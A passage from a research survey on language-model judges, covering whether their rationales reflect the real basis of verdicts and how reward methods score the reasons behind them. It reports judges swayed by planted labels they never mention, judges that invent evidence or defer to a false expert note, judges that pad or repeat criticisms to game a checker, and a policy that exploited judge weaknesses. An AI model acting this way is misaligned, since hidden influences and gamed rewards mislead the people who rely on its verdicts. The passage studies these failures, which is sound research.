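The two measures also have different standards. Gemini-3-Pro's reasons match the reference on 94% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, but it recovers only about 40% of annotators' individual points from the same source. Part of that difference may come from Gemini-3-Pro's role in *R-Align*. But a judge that finds the decisive fault in a response and misses the smaller ones would also do well on spurious correctness and poorly on rationale consistency. The gaps between equally accurate judges are more trustworthy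 than either test's absolute figures, because they appear in both tests.

### Coherent arguments for the wrong side

Mikhailov and colleagues' results show that checking whether a rationale supports its own verdict establishes little, though a developer without reference reasons might settle for that check. People compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, including English, Hindi and Yoruba. For each pair, they chose a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. The twelve judges then did the same, giving their reasons before their verdicts.

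To find out which verdict a rationale supports, the researchers showed 390 of the judges' rationales to readers who couldn't see the question or the responses. The sample covered English, Norwegian and Urdu. When a judge had disagreed with the human annotator, readers inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the annotator's from 2%. The rest were mostly unclear. Readers of the same rationale agreed 92% of the time.

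An automatic measure, based on a model that estimates whether one text implies another, gave a lower figure of 65.8% over a much larger set of wrong verdicts. This is probably too low, because on the rationales that people also read, the model recovered 70% of the wrong verdicts, while people recovered 87%.

The judges usually wrote coherent cases for the answers they gave, and seldom reasoned to the right answer and then gave the wrong verdict. A filter that checks only whether a rationale leads to its verdict would therefore accept most of their rationales. Comparing the rationales with the human reasons separated good from bad somewhat better. Rationales for wrong verdicts scored 21 to 23 out of 100 for covering the human reasoning, compared with 36 to 39 for correct verdicts, although the researchers didn't validate this score against people.

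"Wrong" here means different from the label of one annotator, whose work a second person reviewed. Some of the disagreements are mild. In 57% of the cases where the five best judges all rejected the human verdict, they preferred one response and the annotator saw a tie. Mikhailov and colleagues note that a human rationale may leave out other valid reasons.

### Cues that change the verdict but not the explanation

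None of these comparisons can show whether the reasons produced the verdict. To test that, researchers add an irrelevant cue, check whether it changes the verdict, and then check whether the explanation mentions it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this with six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They added false labels to pairs of responses, such as a note that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels without changing the responses and asked the judges again.

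Their measure of the effect is how much more often a judge picks the first response when it has the favoured label:

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first} \mid \text{new, old}) - P(\text{first} \mid \text{old, new})$$

A shift of 30 points means the dates determined the verdict on at least 30 of 100 pairs. If the explanations were complete, at least 30% of them would mention the dates.

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: explanations mentioning the date | Stories: shift | Stories: explanations mentioning the date |
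|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories by 71 points, the most of any judge, but its explanations never mentioned them. Labels that called an author educated or uneducated had a similarly large effect, shifting Qwen3-235B's verdicts on stories by 74 points, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. Judges also favoured responses labelled as human-written over those labelled as written by a language model, and their explanations almost never gave the label as a reason.

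Gemma and Qwen were exceptions on factual answers, where they often cited the date, but citing it didn't make them less biased. They also mentioned ethnicity labels in 25% and 46% of their explanations of factual verdicts, although those labels had almost no consistent effect on their choices. An explanation can therefore omit a cue that affected the verdict or cite one that didn't.

Relying on the date can be reasonable for factual questions, because an answer from 1950 may be out of date. It is harder to defend for stories, where the explanations mentioned the date least. The prompt asked for the verdict first and a brief reason second, so the reason couldn't have produced the verdict. The results therefore show that explanations given after a verdict can leave out something that influenced it, but not whether judges that reason first would do better.

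Related studies found similar results. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, found that GPT-4o and Gemini never mentioned the planted labels that shifted their verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels on summaries and found that judges often adjusted their explanations to fit the new labels. More structured prompts reduced this, but the study gives no confidence intervals.

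Another approach examines the model's internal activity instead of its explanation. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. The models often switched to that option and wrote reasoning that never mentioned the hint. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could predict this behaviour before the models wrote any reasoning. The result resembles Na's finding that a guardrail's verdict was largely readable near the start of its rationale, although the models here weren't acting as judges.

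Researchers can also edit a decisive fact, as Kang and colleagues did in each criminal case. The two kinds of test complement each other because a sound judge should ignore the planted date and respond to the edited fact.

### Judges that find the evidence and then overrule it

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict may not base that verdict on the evidence, even when it has tools to check the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task. After recording each judge's verdict, they repeated the test with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

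In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge passed the work after confirming that all 200 rows had arrived. With the false note, it confirmed the same thing but failed the work.

Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that were correct without it. Three models compared the runs with and without the note and sorted the failures into three types. For the two Claude judges, the most common type was what Brown and colleagues call over-trust, in which the judge investigates, states the right conclusion and then gives the verdict in the note. Over-trust made up 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus 4.7's. The smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking once they found something that fitted the note. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three models that sorted the failures, and it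 chose the type when all three disagreed.

Over-trust is easier to catch than an unmentioned date, because a reader can see that the judge states one conclusion and then gives a different one. Invented evidence is more dangerous because it makes the verdict look well supported.

The Claude judges reversed more verdicts when they investigated for longer, and Brown and colleagues conclude that telling a judge to look harder won't fix the problem. However, the correlations are weak, at 0.21 and 0.23, and difficult tasks may both take longer and leave a judge less certain. Some deference to an expert is also reasonable. The note led Sonnet 4.6 to correct 30% of the verdicts it had got wrong. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut these corrections from 30% to 12%.

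### Learning to rationalise from another model's text

A judge might pick up such habits from its training rationales. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, tested whether motivated reasoning (arguing towards a conclusion favoured for other reasons) can pass from one model to another in this way. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to favour gambles. When a rule required the guaranteed option, the teacher sometimes rationalised breaking it.

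The teacher wrote reasoning and answers for three sets of prompts. The first allowed either option, the second had the rule requiring the guaranteed option, and the third was 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule. Koghuashvili fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B on each set and, for comparison, trained three more copies on the original model's responses to the same kinds of prompts.

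Students of the motivated teacher became motivated reasoners too. This could happen even when they had trained only on dilemmas where either option was allowed. No answer to those dilemmas could break a rule, so a filter for rule-breaking would have found nothing to remove. The effect also appeared in students based on Gemma and Llama, so it doesn't depend on the student and teacher starting from the same model.

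One plausible explanation is that the students learned to prefer gambles from the harmless examples, and rationalised only when a rule later conflicted with that preference. Filtered judge rationales could carry a bias in the same way. If the rationale writer favours long responses, the filter keeps its rationales on pairs where the longer response is better, and each may look sound. A judge trained on them could still learn to favour length, then write rationales favouring the longer response when it is worse.

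Unlike the teacher's text, label-conditioned rationales don't teach a fixed preference like the one for gambles, because the answer they support changes from pair to pair with the label. They might still teach a judge to argue for whichever side it has already chosen. Koghuashvili's experiment makes both risks more credible, but it didn't measure either because it didn't involve judges.

Removing the worst rationales may not be enough to prevent this kind of transfer. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced two unwanted behaviours in a Gemini model, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely to the model that had written its fine-tuning data. Dropping the examples for some small sets of prompts left the behaviours in place, but having a different model write the responses to those prompts removed them. If judges behave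 the same way, a developer who finds bad reasons in a set of rationales may do better to have a different model write the rationales than to delete the bad examples.

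## Rewarding sound reasons, and training other models against the judge

Developers can change what a judge is rewarded for, as well as the text it imitates. In verdict-only reinforcement learning, a judge that picks A in the ocean pair earns the same reward whether it counts the animals or calls A "shorter and more elegant". Several newer methods would reward counting the animals more, so they need a way to tell good reasons from bad ones.

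### Requiring the reasons to match a reference

*R-Align* introduces a training method of the same name. Gemini-3-Pro first writes a reference explanation for every training pair, in the same way as for the paper's test data. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The judge reads a pair and writes its reasons and a verdict.
2. A program compares the verdict with the reference label.
3. A checking model finds the decisive points in the reference explanation, ignoring generic remarks, and looks for them in the judge's reasons.
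4. The judge earns 1 if the verdict is correct and its reasons contain the decisive points. Otherwise it earns 0.

Suppose the judge writes eight judgments of the ocean pair. Six pick A, and two of those six mention that B names too many animals. Verdict-only training rewards all six, while R-Align rewards only those two.

Training can require millions of checks, which would have been too expensive with Gemini-3-Pro, so gpt-oss-120b did the checking. Gemini-3-Pro graded the finished judges, so they couldn't score well just by learning gpt-oss-120b's quirks.

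| Judge based on Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Verdict-only reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| R-Align reward | 76.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

The two trained judges had the same starting model, training pairs and settings, so the difference in their results comes from the reward. R-Align reduced spurious correctness on all three datasets without lowering accuracy, and its judge scored 3.9 points higher than the verdict-only judge on RewardBench 2. With Qwen3-8B, spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 44.6% with verdict-only reward and 34.6% with R-Align.

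The R-Align reward also carries more information than the verdict-only reward, because on every pair it gives the judge some indication of what Gemini-3-Pro treats as decisive. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning a stronger model's judgments, and the experiment doesn't control for that.

Those opinions are least reliable on pairs without human reviews, where the references are label-conditioned. If Gemini-3-Pro gives a weak reason for a doubtful label, the judge has to give the same reason to earn its reward. *R-Align* lists this reliance on synthetic references as a limitation.

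### Scoring a ranked list of human reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues avoid synthetic references by training only on HelpSteer3, where annotators wrote down their reasons. The judge lists its reasons from most to least important and then gives a verdict. A smaller Qwen model matches the list with the annotators' reasons, as in the rationale consistency test.

The score for the list is its average precision, a measure from search engine research that gives more credit for matches near the top:

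$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, h_k, \qquad R = \text{AP} \times c$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of human reasons. $h_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. $c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge lists five, of which the first and third match. The precision is 1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third, so the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the same two reasons came fourth and fifth, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. If the verdict is wrong, the score is 0 for either list.

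The reward has to depend on the verdict as well as the reasons. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

They compared this reward with a verdict-only reward in the same training procedure. Starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a gain of about 22 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose by 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 points on JudgeBench.

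Before training, the judge's rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 was 25%. It fell to 21% with verdict-only reward and rose to 37% with the combined reward. The gain was much smaller on the creative-writing test, where consistency started at 23.9%, fell to 16.8% with verdict-only reward and reached 25.3% with the combined reward. On unfamiliar data, the combined reward therefore helped mainly by preventing the decline that verdict-only training causes.

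That damage is visible in the judges' lists of reasons. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 label flaws in individual reasons. Before training, 17.8% of reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. Verdict-only training raised this to 62.0%, as would happen if the judge picked a winner first and then looked for things to praise. Training with the combined reward lowered it to 0.05%. The drop may partly reflect a change of style, because the annotators' points in the paper's examples are nearly all faults, so a judge rewarded for matching them would rarely be rewarded for praise.

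The combined reward may also help the judge learn more from easy pairs. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight judgments of each pair and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight verdicts are correct, a verdict-only reward gives them equal scores and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Adding a graded score for the reasons still gives the judgments different scores.

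### Ranking justifications of the same verdict

Few datasets include human reasons. In DECERT, the method that Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, propose, a model checks each rationale against the two responses themselves, with no reference explanation. The method still needs reference labels. It has five steps:

1. For each pair, GPT-4o writes three judgments and Qwen3-8B writes five.
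2. Checking models score each rationale from 0 to 1 on soundness, coverage and decision support. The geometric mean of the three is its quality score, so one very low score can't hide behind two high ones.
3. If some of the eight verdicts are correct and others wrong, the best correct judgment and the worst wrong one form a training pair.
4. If all eight are correct, the judgments with the best and worst rationales form a pair, provided that their quality scores differ by more than 0.25. If all eight are wrong, the item drops out.
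5. The judge first imitates the best judgments, then learns by direct preference optimisation to favour the better judgment in each pair.

Soundness measures whether the claims in a rationale are true and follow from one another. A conclusion gets no more credit than the weakest claim it rests on. For coverage, a model that hasn't seen any rationale lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison. The coverage score is the weighted share of those issues that the rationale addresses with valid claims.

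Decision support measures whether the stated comparisons are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $\omega_k$, and the weights sum to 1. If the rationale settles a criterion, $d_k$ is 1 when A is better, 0 for a tie and −1 when B is better. For a verdict of A,

$$\text{decision support} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \sum_{k\ \text{settled}} \omega_k d_k - \sum_{k\ \text{not settled}} \omega_k\Big)$$

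Any criterion the rationale leaves out counts fully against the verdict. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. On the ocean pair, a rationale that shows only that B broke the instruction scores (1 + 0.30 − 0.70)/2, or 0.30. If it adds that the responses tie on everything else, it scores 0.65. Mentioning the ties makes the argument more complete, but it also means that thorough rationales score higher than short ones that give the decisive reason.

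In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, two responses calculate how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A gives the correct answer, 6.62 hours, while response B makes a conversion error and gives about five minutes. Two judgments pick A. One identifies the error and has a quality score of 0.981. The other calls five minutes "factually correct", favours A mainly for its presentation, and scores 0.488. A filter that checks only the verdict would keep both judgments, while DECERT trains the judge to prefer the first.

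The final data contained about 8,000 preference pairs, of which about 3,000 compared two correct judgments. Sun and colleagues also selected data from the same source by verdict alone and trained judges on it.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, selected by verdict | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DECERT | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, selected by verdict | 73.5% | 48.3% |
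| Qwen3-8B, DECERT | 76.2% | 52.0% |

These gains of about three or four points are the fairest measure of the method. Comparisons with other groups' judges are harder to trust. For example, Sun and colleagues measured GRAM-R² at 69.8% on RM-Bench, but its developers had reported 85.7%.

The pairs of correct judgments seem to help. Adding them to verdict-based training raised the share of RM-Bench comparisons that the Llama judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. But they also added training data, and no control used randomly chosen pairs of correct judgments.

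Sun and colleagues also changed an important issue in one response from each of 1,000 pairs. With DECERT, the Llama judge's rationale took account of the change in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. This is better evidence of sound judging than a higher quality score, because a judge can't pass the test by repeating a stock explanation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it still doesn't prove the written reasons produced the verdict.

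The weakest part of DECERT is the list of issues used for the coverage score. On 500 examples with issues marked by people, GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the lists, found only 29% of those issues, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched one marked by people. The full quality score detected 89.5% of rationales with invented evidence but 67.4% of those with key issues removed. It also fell for 16.5% of rationales after the researchers added a true point in favour of the losing response, so a judge trained on these scores may learn to leave out fair concessions.

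### Judges that learn to please the checker

When a checking model controls the reward, the judge can raise its reward by exploiting the checker's mistakes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* documents two cases of this. Its method, RM-NLHF, gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and adds a bonus if the judge's main points overlap enough with those in a human critique.

At first, the researchers measured overlap as the share of the human points that the judge recovered. The judge learned to write many criticisms, since each one was another chance to match a human point. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers then switched to an F1 score, which also penalises criticisms that match nothing. In long training runs, the judge learned to repeat the same criticism. The reward for reasons kept rising as the reward for verdicts fell, until the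 researchers told the checker to look for repetition.

Wang and colleagues' average-precision reward has a similar loophole. Adding a reason to the end of the list normally doesn't lower the reward and might raise it by matching. They didn't limit the number of reasons during training, but they fixed it when they tested rationale consistency, so longer lists can't explain the rise to 37%.

A checker can also go out of date. RM-NLHF trains a second model to predict the bonus for pairs that have no human critique. When the researchers left this second model fixed, its accuracy fell during training because the judge's writing drifted away from the examples the second model had learned from. Updating it continually on new judgments kept it accurate.

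Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to find errors in mathematical proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. If they rewarded only the score, the judge could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the flaws. They therefore had experts rate the judge's analyses, trained a checker on those ratings, and multiplied the score reward by the checker's rating. The checker's average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy. But the judge had been trained to earn high ratings from this checker, so the rise doesn't show by itself that the judge invented fewer flaws.

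*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) bases the reward on expert annotations instead. Its checker ignores any numerical score and compares the errors a judge reports with the errors experts marked. However, the checker uses the same instructions in training and testing, so a judge that learned to exploit them would also do well on the test.

### Two equally accurate judges, two different policies

A judge's reasons would matter most if they affected the models it trains. *R-Align* tested this with Qwen3-8B as the policy. For each prompt, another model wrote a fixed comparison answer. The policy received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its response to that answer and −1 if not. Responses much longer than the comparison answer automatically received −1, so the policy couldn't win by length alone.

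One policy was trained against RRM-32B and another against Qwen3-14B, which is about as accurate but has much lower spurious correctness. Both policies earned steadily higher rewards. On separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the scores of the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed.

The comparison shows that two judges with nearly the same benchmark accuracy can have very different effects on a policy. But the judges also differ in size and training, so we can't conclude that bad reasons caused the collapse. Qwen3-14B is also from the same model family as the policy, which might have helped.

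*R-Align* supports the causal claim with correlations across the judges it used for policy training. Judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the average results of the policies they trained, while the share of verdicts that were correct and had matching reasons correlated at 0.95. These correlations come from seven judges and depend heavily on one of them, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the paper's scores are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Accuracy is then no longer a poor predictor, though the stricter measure still correlates more strongly, as it does on the other two benchmarks.

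Spurious correctness may be a useful warning sign, but it evidently doesn't determine how well a policy trained against the judge performs. Verdict-only training raised Qwen3-14B's spurious correctness, yet the policy trained against the resulting judge averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 of the policy trained against the original Qwen3-14B.

### When high scores come from fooling the judge

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, treating its scores as correct by definition. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and scored the results with the gold judge, so they could see when a policy earned high scores from its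 own judge but not from the gold judge.

The non-reasoning judges learned only to output the score. The reasoning judges first imitated the gold judge's reasoning traces and scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The gold judge had reasoned before giving each score, so these traces were not label-conditioned.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually earned high scores from that judge and falling scores from the gold judge. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. When policies were trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, their gold-judge scores rose too, most sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. With the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, gold-judge scores still fell, but less severely.

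The gold judge's traces were essential. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the traces. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's scoring criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
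| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning, gold traces first | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 8B, reasoning, gold traces first | 89.3 | Rose |

The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ by less than a point in agreement with the gold judge, but only one of them trained a policy that the gold judge scored highly. The 14-billion-parameter judge that received the gold judge's criteria for each prompt agreed with it more closely than either, but also failed to train such a policy. These results suggest that benchmark agreement can fail to predict how well a judge trains a policy. They are much better evidence for this than the RRM-32B comparison, because these judges come from one model family and learned from one source of labels.

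Policies also improved as the traces that the judges learned from got longer, from an average of 43 tokens to 200 and then to nearly 1,000.

However, Liu and colleagues found that their highest-scoring Llama policy had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges instead of giving users better answers. It did this in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. Changing the gold judge's instructions to guard against it didn't help.

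By imitating the gold judge's reasoning, the reasoning judges may have copied its weaknesses along with its standards. A policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses could then get undeservedly high scores from the gold judge too. The non-reasoning judges probably had different weaknesses, which would explain why policies that exploited them didn't also exploit the gold judge. Training on the gold judge's reasoning made the smaller judges match it more closely, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them better at judging quality.

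### Gains on tests that a model grades

The exploit also worked outside the experiment. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, higher than several leading models of 2025. Arena-Hard v2 is a common benchmark in which a model, here GPT-4.1, compares responses.

Wang and colleagues used the same benchmark to test their judges as reward models. Their policy started from a lightly fine-tuned Qwen model that scored 41.1% on creative writing. Training against the verdict-only judge raised this to 62.0%, and training against the combined-reward judge raised it to 69.1%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals. They attribute the seven-point gain in creative writing to closer checking of requirements such as word limits. That is plausible, and they trained for only 90 steps, whereas the Llama policy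 needed 700 or more before its scores rose sharply. Still, a model-graded score alone can't rule out that the policy learned partly to produce what judges score highly.

RM-NLHF has the same difficulty. A policy trained against its judge beat one trained against a verdict-only judge in 52.3% of Arena-Hard v2 comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four grading models. The winning policy's answers were also shorter, so a grader preference for longer answers can't explain the result. Using four graders makes the result less reliable than it might seem, because Mikhailov and colleagues found that strong judges often make the same mistakes.

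*R-Align* tested its policies on eight benchmarks. Five, covering maths, science, code and precise instructions, have answers that a program can check. The other three test open-ended conversation, with a model grading the responses. The averages below separate the two groups.

| Judge that trained the policy | All eight tests | Five checkable tests | Three open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
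| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict-only reward | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align reward | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict-only reward | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align reward | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

R-Align beat verdict-only reward by 2.1 points overall with the smaller judge and 2.3 with the larger. All of the improvement over the original policy came from the open-ended tests. Every policy got slightly worse on the checkable tests, which the paper describes as a known side effect of training on preferences. R-Align's policies lost 1.7 and 1.2 points less on these tests than the verdict-only ones. Those differences are small and may come from single training runs, but the policies can't have produced them by exploiting a model grader.

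RM-NLHF has firmer evidence from using its judge to select answers, without training a policy. On HumanEval+, a coding benchmark that runs the code, its judge and a verdict-only judge each chose one of eight candidate programs per problem. A single attempt succeeded 77.1% of the time. The verdict-only judge's choices had a 75.0% success rate, slightly worse than no selection, and the RM-NLHF judge's had an 86.0% success rate. On competition maths, the gap was only 1.6 points. A judge is harder to exploit in this setting because the model that writes the candidates isn't trained on the judge's scores.

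Policy training can also produce results that hold up when people check them. Shao and colleagues trained a proof-writing model against their judge and had experts grade its best proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These scores came from an extensive search with many rounds of checking and revision. Shao and colleagues didn't report training a proof writer against a judge trained without the checker's reward, so nobody knows how much rewarding sound reasons contributed.
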